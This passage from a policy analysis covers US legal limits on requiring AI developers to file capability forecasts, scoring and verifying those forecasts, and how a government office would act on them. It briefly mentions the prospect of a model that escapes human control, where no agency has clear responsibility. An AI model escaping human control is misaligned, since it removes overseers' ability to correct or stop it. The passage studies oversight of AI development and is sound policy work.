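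Mehra thinks courts could apply the doctrine to compulsory AI reports. Compliance could be expensive and delay products, and the subject is politically important. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 80 of them, while Congress passed very few of the more than 120 bills before it. A court could conclude that Congress had not yet decided how to regulate AI.

This argument is weaker against a survey than against a rule that restricts AI development. The EPA's plan would have changed how the country produced its electricity, while a company may spend a few weeks on a forecast and remains free to train and sell the model. Routine surveys also cover many politically important subjects.

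Mehra suggests that a president could avoid the major questions doctrine by responding to a specific foreign threat, because courts give presidents more freedom in foreign affairs. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), for example, the Supreme Court reviewed restrictions on entry to the United States very deferentially and upheld them. But Mehra wrote before the Court's 2026 tariff ruling, in which three justices applied the doctrine to a president's emergency powers. A foreign threat may therefore not be enough to avoid it.

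Under *Chevron* (1984), courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the Commerce Department claimed that its power to "obtain information" included ordering a new forecast, a court might consider that view but would not have to accept it.

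Congress can still give officials discretion under *Loper Bright*, and the Defense Production Act lets the president decide what information is necessary or appropriate. A court would probably decide for itself whether a new forecast counts as information and whether the survey serves the act's purpose. If it answered yes to both, it might defer to officials on which capabilities to ask about.

A dedicated statute would avoid most of these problems because Congress could explicitly require the forecasts. Congress could define the thresholds, name the covered companies or set a test for coverage, and let an agency add new capabilities under a stated standard. Courts very rarely strike down federal laws for giving an agency too much discretion. The statute would still be subject to the First Amendment and the duty to pay for a taking, but Congress could hold hearings and record evidence that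 forecasts are useful, which would help the government defend the law.

### Procedures for asking

An agency normally has to publish a draft rule, take public comments, respond to the important ones and explain its final choice. A court can strike down the rule if the agency skips these steps or ignores a serious objection. Rules under the Defense Production Act follow their own version of this process, with at least 30 days for comments. Agencies can sometimes skip the comment period in an emergency, but they would find that hard to justify for quarterly forecasts.

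The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another process, which applies even to a survey without a formal rule. It generally covers any federal request that puts the same questions to ten or more people or companies within a year. The agency must:

- publish the proposed questions and take comments for 60 days
- revise them, estimate the time companies will need to answer, and explain how it will use the information
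- send the request to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which takes comments for another 30 days and normally has up to 60 days to decide
- put the approval number on the form, and renew the approval at least every three years

If the agency published its questions on September 1 and each stage took the full time, it could send the form to developers around the end of December, just in time for the January forecast. Officials would therefore have to settle the questions by late summer.

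An agency probably couldn't avoid OMB's approval process by surveying only nine developers, because OMB's regulations presume that a request to most of an industry reaches at least ten companies. In an emergency, OMB can quickly grant approval lasting up to 180 days, which could help after a surprising test result. The Bureau of Industry and Security has had a general approval for its industry surveys and might be able to move faster if that approval covered questions about future capabilities.

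If an agency skips this process, its request will lack a valid approval number, and the government generally can't punish a company for ignoring it. Courts have mostly refused to excuse people on this ground when Congress itself imposed the duty, which is another advantage of a dedicated statute.

### Which limits could defeat which design

Bullock and colleagues declined to estimate how likely a legal challenge to any particular use of existing powers would be to succeed, because too much depends on the details. The rankings below are therefore rough. They assume that officials follow the required procedures, that the survey relies on the Defense Production Act, and that Congress passes a statute for the other two designs. In each column, 1 marks the limit most likely to defeat the design.

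| Limit | Confidential survey | Confidential statutory duty | Public forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | 2 (fairly low risk) | 1 (fairly low) | 1 (high) |
| Agency power | 1 (moderate) | 5 (very low) | 5 (very low) |
| Searches and privacy | 4 (low) | 2 (low) | 4 (very low) |
| Trade secrets | 5 (very low) | 3 (very low) | 2 (moderate) |
| Procedure | 3 (low) | 4 (very low) | 3 (low) |

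Officials could considerably reduce the survey's main risk by asking only for existing forecasts and tying them to a specific defense decision. The statutory duty is the safest of the three designs, though a court could still block it if it followed the 2024 ruling on reports about risks to children.

A requirement to publish forecasts would probably fail in the Ninth Circuit if the court treated it like a requirement to publish climate-risk reports. It might be more likely to survive in courts that apply *Zauderer* more broadly. A legislature that wants to inform the public could instead have the agency collect forecasts confidentially and publish its own estimate of when at least one developer will cross a threshold. Developers would not have to make any public statement, and the agency could give a range of dates wide enough to avoid revealing any one company's plans.

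## How a government would check a forecast and act on it

The US military already pays AI companies for something close to capability forecasts. The Intercept (2026) quotes Pentagon contracts under which frontier developers would help the military understand the risks of their next models and "avoid strategic surprise". In *AI Giants Work Hand in Hand With the Pentagon Contracts Reveal*, the AI Now Institute recounts the objection of its chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, that companies reporting the risks of their own products have a conflict of interest. She prefers independent assessment. Her objection applies equally to forecasts required by law.

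A developer that expects restrictions has a reason to report a low probability. When it is raising money or bidding for a defense contract, it has a reason to exaggerate how soon its models will be powerful. It may do both at the same time, so officials should compare its forecast with what it tells investors. A vague statement, such as "future models may provide meaningful assistance", is often the company's safest choice because no outcome could prove it wrong. Officials can reject any form that lacks a probability, a deadline or a defined test, but a precise number that is dishonest is harder to detect.

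### Scoring the forecasts

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a developer believes the probability is p but reports r, its expected score is

p(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − p)r<sup>2</sup> = p(1 − p) + (r − p)<sup>2</sup>

The term p(1 − p) is the part of the expected penalty that comes from uncertainty, which the developer can't avoid. The term (r − p)<sup>2</sup> is the added penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if the developer reports what it believes. Suppose it believes the probability is 60%. An honest report has an expected penalty of 0.6 × 0.4<sup>2</sup> + 0.4 × 0.6<sup>2</sup> = 0.24. If it reports 10%, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 0.9<sup>2</sup> + 0.4 × 0.1<sup>2</sup> = 0.49, about twice as much.

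This works on average, but dangerous capabilities arrive too rarely for the average to mean much. There is a 40% chance that the capability doesn't arrive by the deadline, and then the dishonest developer gets a better score (0.01) than an honest one would have (0.36). After three independent forecasts like this, the dishonest developer would still have a 35% chance of the better total. After ten, that chance falls to about 5%, but a company might take years to make ten such forecasts.

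A larger problem is that the developer cares about more than its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who will move a ceremony into a banquet hall if rain is likely enough. A forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

Suppose the government delays any model with a forecast of 50% or more, and a delay would cost an AI developer $200 million. The developer believes the probability is 60%. It can avoid the delay by reporting 49%, which raises its expected Brier score by only 0.11<sup>2</sup>, or 0.0121. To make honesty cheaper, the government would have to charge more than $16 billion per point of Brier score.

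Boutilier's solution is to pay forecasters enough to offset what they lose from the decision. Here, the government would have to pay the developer about $200 million for admitting that its model might be dangerous, which few legislatures would accept. If officials overestimated the loss, companies would have a reason to exaggerate the danger. Boutilier shows that a decision maker with only a rough estimate of the forecaster's stake generally can't guarantee honesty, but can limit how much the forecaster will misreport.

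Companies may also misreport because they dislike risk. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) explains that a rule that rewards honesty in someone who cares only about the average score may fail with someone who dislikes risk, and that quadratic rules such as the Brier score are a common example. Under the Brier score, an honest report of 60% leads to a penalty of either 0.16 or 0.36. A report of 50% leads to a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, and a cautious company might accept the slightly worse average for the certainty.

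Scores are therefore more useful as a record than as a basis for fines. Officials who know that a company's past forecasts were consistently too low can adjust for that when they read its next one.

### Looking behind the number

The simplest check is to compare companies' forecasts. If two developers with similar models report 60% and a third reports 10%, officials can ask the third to explain the difference. It may have a good reason, such as having removed virology papers from its training data. The comparison requires a common test, but experts told IAPS that an evaluation built for one company's model can't always be used on another's. Comparing forecasts also won't reveal the problem if every company understates the danger.

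Internal documents are better evidence of what a company believes. Officials could ask for the forecasting team's drafts, the test results it used and any estimate that went to the board. They could also look at spending. A company that reports a 10% chance of a dangerous model in August, but has ordered the safeguards for one, probably believes a higher number. For a similar problem, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a verifier use a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a document, to check that a company's claims in one place match its claims elsewhere. A company could file such a code for its internal forecast in January without revealing the contents, and officials could later confirm that nobody had rewritten the forecast.

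Interviews can uncover opinions that nobody wrote down. Wasil and colleagues point out that officials already hold regular interviews in nuclear security and aviation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that Nvidia's framework describes interviews with engineering teams as a source of early warning signs that supplements its formal tests. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* shows that the method is practical. Researchers at frontier companies discussed expected progress for 40 to 60 minutes each, under a promise of anonymity. If officials asked 20 of a developer's researchers about August and the median answer was 55%, the developer would need a good explanation for filing a forecast of 10%.

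Employees may be less open with a government than with academics, particularly if a bad report would lower the value of their shares. Anonymity is also hard to protect when a company can see who talked to an inspector for longest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests giving all employees visits of equal length, but says this is impractical at companies with around 100,000 staff. It also suggests showing employees the company's declarations about their own work so they can point out errors. A researcher who ran the laboratory test could confirm the score of 71% in a few minutes.

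Some employees will come forward without an interview if the law protects them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that companies are less likely to make misleading statements if staff can safely report them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that American whistleblower protections are generally weaker for private employees than for public employees, and that covering contractors improves accountability but costs more. Covering them matters for forecasts because outside testers often produce the evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates on their investigations, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out that such channels don't show regulators a company's normal operations. A forecasting law should expressly protect someone who reports that the filed estimate differs from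 the internal one, because that person may have no evidence of present danger.

Protected employees also need somewhere to report their concerns. Wasil and colleagues recommend a hotline with staff trained to recognize AI emergencies. In one of their scenarios, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom to contact or whether anyone would take them seriously. CSET's *Beyond Corporate Promises* recommends that Congress empower a government body to handle sensitive disclosures and give legal protection to outside researchers as well as whistleblowers.

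Finally, someone other than the developer should run the test that shows whether the forecast was right. A company that predicted 10% has a reason to run a weak test in September. Government testers could run the test or watch the company do it. *Frontier AI Auditing* adds that auditors should judge companies against standards and not only against their own claims, since a company that claims very little can easily meet them. If a developer never made an internal estimate, it would have no documents that contradicted its form, but an auditor could still ask whether it had tested its current model with enough computing power and the best available tools.

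### False forecasts and mistaken ones

American securities law already distinguishes between a company that lies about the future and one that misjudges it. In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor that protects public companies from some investor lawsuits over failed predictions. Under the U.S. Code, a company is protected if it labels a statement as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" about what could make the results differ. It is also protected if investors can't prove that an executive made or approved the statement with "actual knowledge" that it was false or misleading. In the pathogen example, the last two rows of the January form would serve as the cautionary statements, because they list the assumptions and what would change the estimate.

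The word "or" joins these two protections, and in *Harris v. Ivax* (1999) a federal appeals court considered a company's knowledge irrelevant where its warnings were adequate. Horwich argues that a company that knows its statement is false should lose the protection. A forecasting law should adopt Horwich's rule. Otherwise a developer whose staff believed the probability was 60% could report 10%, attach adequate warnings and face no penalty.

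Other parts of the safe harbor would need to change. It applies only to private lawsuits, but a forecasting law would also have to limit when the government could punish a company. It creates no duty to update a prediction, which would be a serious gap because a test in May can greatly change the forecast for August. Because the safe harbor depends on what executives knew, a company might also keep them uninformed. To discourage this, a forecasting law could require a named executive to certify that the estimate reflects the views of the people who made it.

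| What the developer did | Reasonable consequence |
|---|---|
| Believed 50%, filed 50%, and no dangerous model arrived | None, except that it explains the error in its next forecast |
| Believed 60% and filed 10% | Penalty for a knowing falsehood |
| Filed 10% without looking at its own test results | Penalty for skipping the required work, even if the forecast proves right |
| Gave the laboratory score as 58% when it was 71% | Correction if it was an honest slip; penalty if the company was careless or lied |
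| Filed 50% honestly in January and hid a much higher test score in May | Penalty for failing to update |

Kolt and colleagues suggest sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate misreporting. Such sanctions are fair for facts such as test scores but riskier for forecast probabilities, because a court would judge the forecast after learning the outcome, and even careful experts have made large errors in this field. For a voluntary scheme, Kolt and colleagues suggest that companies pay a deposit, refunded in stages as long as they take part in good faith.

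A safe harbor does not guarantee good forecasts. According to FindLaw's *Securities Litigation*, the Securities and Exchange Commission observed that companies did not use the 1995 law to publish more or better predictions, perhaps because courts had given little guidance on how it applied. Those predictions were voluntary. AI developers would be legally required to file a forecast, so the safe harbor would mainly give them less reason to make it vague.

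Developers may worry more about forecasts that prove right, since victims could use them as evidence that the company foresaw the harm. Kolt and colleagues propose protection from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme, and IAPS points to a 2015 law that protects companies that share information about cyber threats. The protection should cover filing a forecast but not the harm itself. Otherwise, a company could escape liability for a reckless release by predicting the consequences.

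### One report through a receiving office

IAPS's proposed early warning system has three roles. "Finders" discover a dangerous capability, a government "coordinator" receives their reports, and "defenders" are the agencies and companies that can reduce the harm. The system focuses on existing models, but IAPS recommends in a footnote also considering the projected capabilities of models that developers plan to train. The pathogen developer's form would fit that recommendation.

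In January the developer files the form online, with an electronic signature that shows it comes from a credible source. The coordinator's staff check that it is complete and concerns biology, and keep only the information needed to pass it on. They then decide how urgent it is. IAPS recommends adapting a system from cybersecurity that sorts reports by the response they need, with labels such as "track", "attend" and "act". Everyone has to agree on what the ratings behind the labels mean, since one official might take a "high" danger to mean 10 expected deaths and another 1,000. For a forecast, the staff would also need to consider how likely the danger is and how soon it could arrive. A 50% chance of a dangerous model within eight months might deserve "attend".

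The coordinator sends the form to a working group on biological threats, which the Defense Department or the health department would lead under IAPS's proposal. In IAPS's biological example, a military laboratory confirms the reported capability by experiment. No laboratory can confirm a forecast, but the group could check the scores of 58% and 71% by repeating the test questions on the current model and the small trial version. It could also ask DNA synthesis companies to improve their screening, which mostly looks for similarity to known pathogens and could miss a new design.

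In May the developer reports the half-trained model's score. If it is below 65%, the August estimate falls to 25%, as stated in the January form, and the coordinator might downgrade the case to "track". If the score is high, the group arranges for independent testers to start as soon as training ends in August. If they find a ratio of 2 or more in their trial, the case becomes "act" and goes to the National Security Council, which coordinates the federal response to emergencies.

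IAPS estimated in 2024 that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Ten companies that filed quarterly forecasts for four capabilities would produce 160 a year, so forecasts alone would not overwhelm it. But that budget doesn't cover the defenders' work, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports doesn't guarantee the capacity to act on them. That capacity would be weakest for autonomy, because no existing agency is clearly responsible for a model that escapes human control. IAPS proposes that the coordinator take charge of such cases until someone more suitable is found.

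How honest companies are would also depend on which office receives their forecasts. The Bureau of Industry and Security has experience collecting such reports, but it could also use export controls to restrict a company's models. IAPS thought companies might have fewer concerns about the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, because its parent agency is not a regulator. CAISI would lose much of this advantage if Congress gave it the enforcement powers in the draft SAFE AI Act.

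### What a forecast can justify by itself

An action is worth taking if the probability of the capability, multiplied by the harm the action would prevent, exceeds its cost. Suppose better DNA screening costs $5 million and would prevent $100 million of expected harm if the capability arrived. It would be worth doing at any probability above 5%. Delaying the model's release might cost $500 million and prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so it would be worth doing only at a probability above 50%.

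The developer's January estimate is 50%, but with different biologists it could have been as low as 28% or as high as 73%. Officials should pay for the screening at any of those figures. They can't decide from that range whether to delay the release, so they should wait for the trial of the finished model.

| Action | Is a forecast enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Improve DNA screening or repair weaknesses in infrastructure | Yes | Useful even if the forecast is wrong |
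| Reserve testers, hold an emergency drill or draft a response plan | Yes | Cheap and easy to cancel |
| Require better protection for the weights before training ends | Usually | Thieves can copy the weights as soon as they exist |
| Require a test partway through training | Yes | Produces the evidence for stronger measures |
| Block release or withdraw a model | No | Expensive, and officials can test the model first |
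| Stop a training run | Only in extreme cases | Very expensive, but waiting may be irreversible |

Emergency drills are also a recommendation of Wasil and colleagues, who would use them to find weaknesses in the government's plans before a crisis.

The last row of the table is the most disputed. Barnett argues that governments should prevent catastrophically dangerous models from being trained, because nobody can later prove that a developer has deleted every copy. Training creates many copies across different chips. He also recommends acting early instead of waiting for clearer signals, because nobody knows in advance where the points of no return are. If he is right, always waiting to test the finished model would sometimes fail when it mattered most, particularly for models that can automate AI research.

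His argument justifies more than preparation, but it doesn't make forecasts more accurate. A reasonable compromise is to let a forecast trigger tests during training, and let the results justify a halt. The pathogen developer could then have to stop in May if its half-trained model was already close to the threshold. The tests would still miss a model that improved suddenly between May and August, so officials would have to decide how much of that risk to accept. Tying the expensive restrictions to tests also reduces the incentive to understate the forecast, since reporting 49% instead of 60% would no longer save the company $200 million.

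### Risks of collecting forecasts

An office with every leading developer's forecasts would be an attractive target for spies. A foreign government could learn from the dates which company was ahead and when its weights would be most worth stealing, and might learn from the evidence how to train a similar model. Criminals could learn when to look for a new capability. IAPS recommends extremely strong security and says the coordinator should collect only what it needs to direct a report to the right people. Officials could go further by storing the dates but reading the detailed evidence at the company's offices.

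Leaks to competitors are more likely than espionage to discourage companies from filing honestly, even where confidentiality law offers some protection. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting access within government, so that a biology report, for example, would reach only some of the participating agencies. They would also remove company names from some reports that go to rivals or outside experts. They admit that readers may still identify a company from the tests it ran. This will often be easy because there are so few frontier developers.

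Forecasts can also encourage governments to race. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) argues for a secure national project that would disrupt similar work by adversaries. Part of its case for urgency is that many people in Silicon Valley expected AI to automate most software engineering within a year. An official forecast with a similar date would be more persuasive than Silicon Valley opinion, and a rival government that learned of it might speed up its own program.

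Barnett suggests that rival governments exchange information about their large data centers and the capabilities of unreleased models, to help each side judge how close the other is to a dangerous capability. IAPS proposes credible signals that the United States won't turn a reported capability into a weapon. Both ideas depend on trust that may not exist, and a government that found itself behind might respond by speeding up its own development. Publishing forecasts only as wide ranges, alongside the planned defenses, would at least give less support to the argument that the country must reach the capability first.

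Officials might also use forecasts against companies they dislike. The June export controls on Anthropic followed an earlier dispute. *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ended its military contracts and ordered defense contractors to stop using its models. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract hours later. Neither the export controls nor the designation depended on a capability forecast, but a filed estimate of 50% would give officials a ready justification for similar action.

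A March 2025 agreement among the Frontier Model Forum's members partly guards against misuse by allowing companies to use information they receive under it only for listed safety and security purposes. A law could apply the same principle to government, for example by barring officials from using forecasts to award contracts or to single out one company for restrictions. Officials would also have to record who read each forecast, and a company that suspected misuse would need a quick way to bring that record before a judge.
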